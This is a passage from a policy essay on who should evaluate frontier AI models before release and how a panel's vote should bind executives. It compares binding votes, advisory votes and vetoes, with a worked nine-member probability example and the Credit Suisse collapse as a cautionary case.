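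Academics don't depend on a developer for their salaries, but Hatheway notes that many rely on companies for computing power. Government staff can have secure access and no financial stake, but they may share their government's inclination to release. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders doubt whether the US government's testing centre has enough expertise and money to examine the newest models. These insiders may have their own reasons to prefer an industry body.

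Better access could make up for some of the missing experience. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to that of its employees. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for such evaluators to have no other significant business with AI developers and to take no payment that depends on their findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay them from a common fund. An academic who had spent a year inside a developer on these terms might judge a model nearly as well as an employee, and could vote on a release panel. Until enough people have done this, a small, well-informed panel is probably better than a large one filled with people who have only read the developer's summary.

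### When to use a binding vote, an advisory vote or a veto

Much of the theory of advisory votes assumes a cautious decision maker and a panel that leans towards release. In an AI company, the executives may favour release more than the panel does, and this possibility is the strongest argument for a binding vote. Suppose a chief executive releases a model whenever she thinks it is more than 60% likely to be safe, and the panel votes honestly, five to four for release. In the nine-member example, that vote implies a 67% chance that the model is safe, so she would release it if the vote were advisory. A binding rule that required six votes for release would stop her, and would cut the share of unsafe models released from 14.5% to 4.2%.

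To get this benefit, the company needs a panel with its own evidence, members the executives cannot dismiss, and a voting threshold set by someone outside the company. If all the members hold shares in the developer, a binding vote may only pass the decision to another group with the same bias. Raising the threshold can then make matters worse if members adjust their votes to it, and the interval rule that corrects this in theory is too fragile to rely on.

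An advisory vote is better than a binding one when the person who receives it is more cautious than the panel and independent of the developer, as a good regulator would be. She can discount a unanimous vote if all the members read the same file, and she can act on the concerns of three members whom a binding two-thirds rule would overrule. She should have to publish her reasons when she departs from the vote, because otherwise she could ignore the panel without consequence. In the United States, an advisory panel could also start work sooner, since a regulator would need a new law to have binding power over releases.

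A veto lets one person stop a release. It suits irreversible harms and evidence that only one member may have. Before a rocket launch, each station reports, and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. If a developer has captured eight of nine panel members, the ninth can still block a dangerous model. But in the nine-member example, at least one member sees an unfavourable sign for 97% of safe products, so a veto based on ordinary doubt would stop almost every release. A member who uses the veto should have to name a specific danger, and the veto should expire unless others renew it. Hastings-Woodhouse would similarly let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

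People may also hesitate to use a veto when it matters. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore say that nobody should rely on a power to stop an AI system until that power has been used, or at least tested in front of independent observers.
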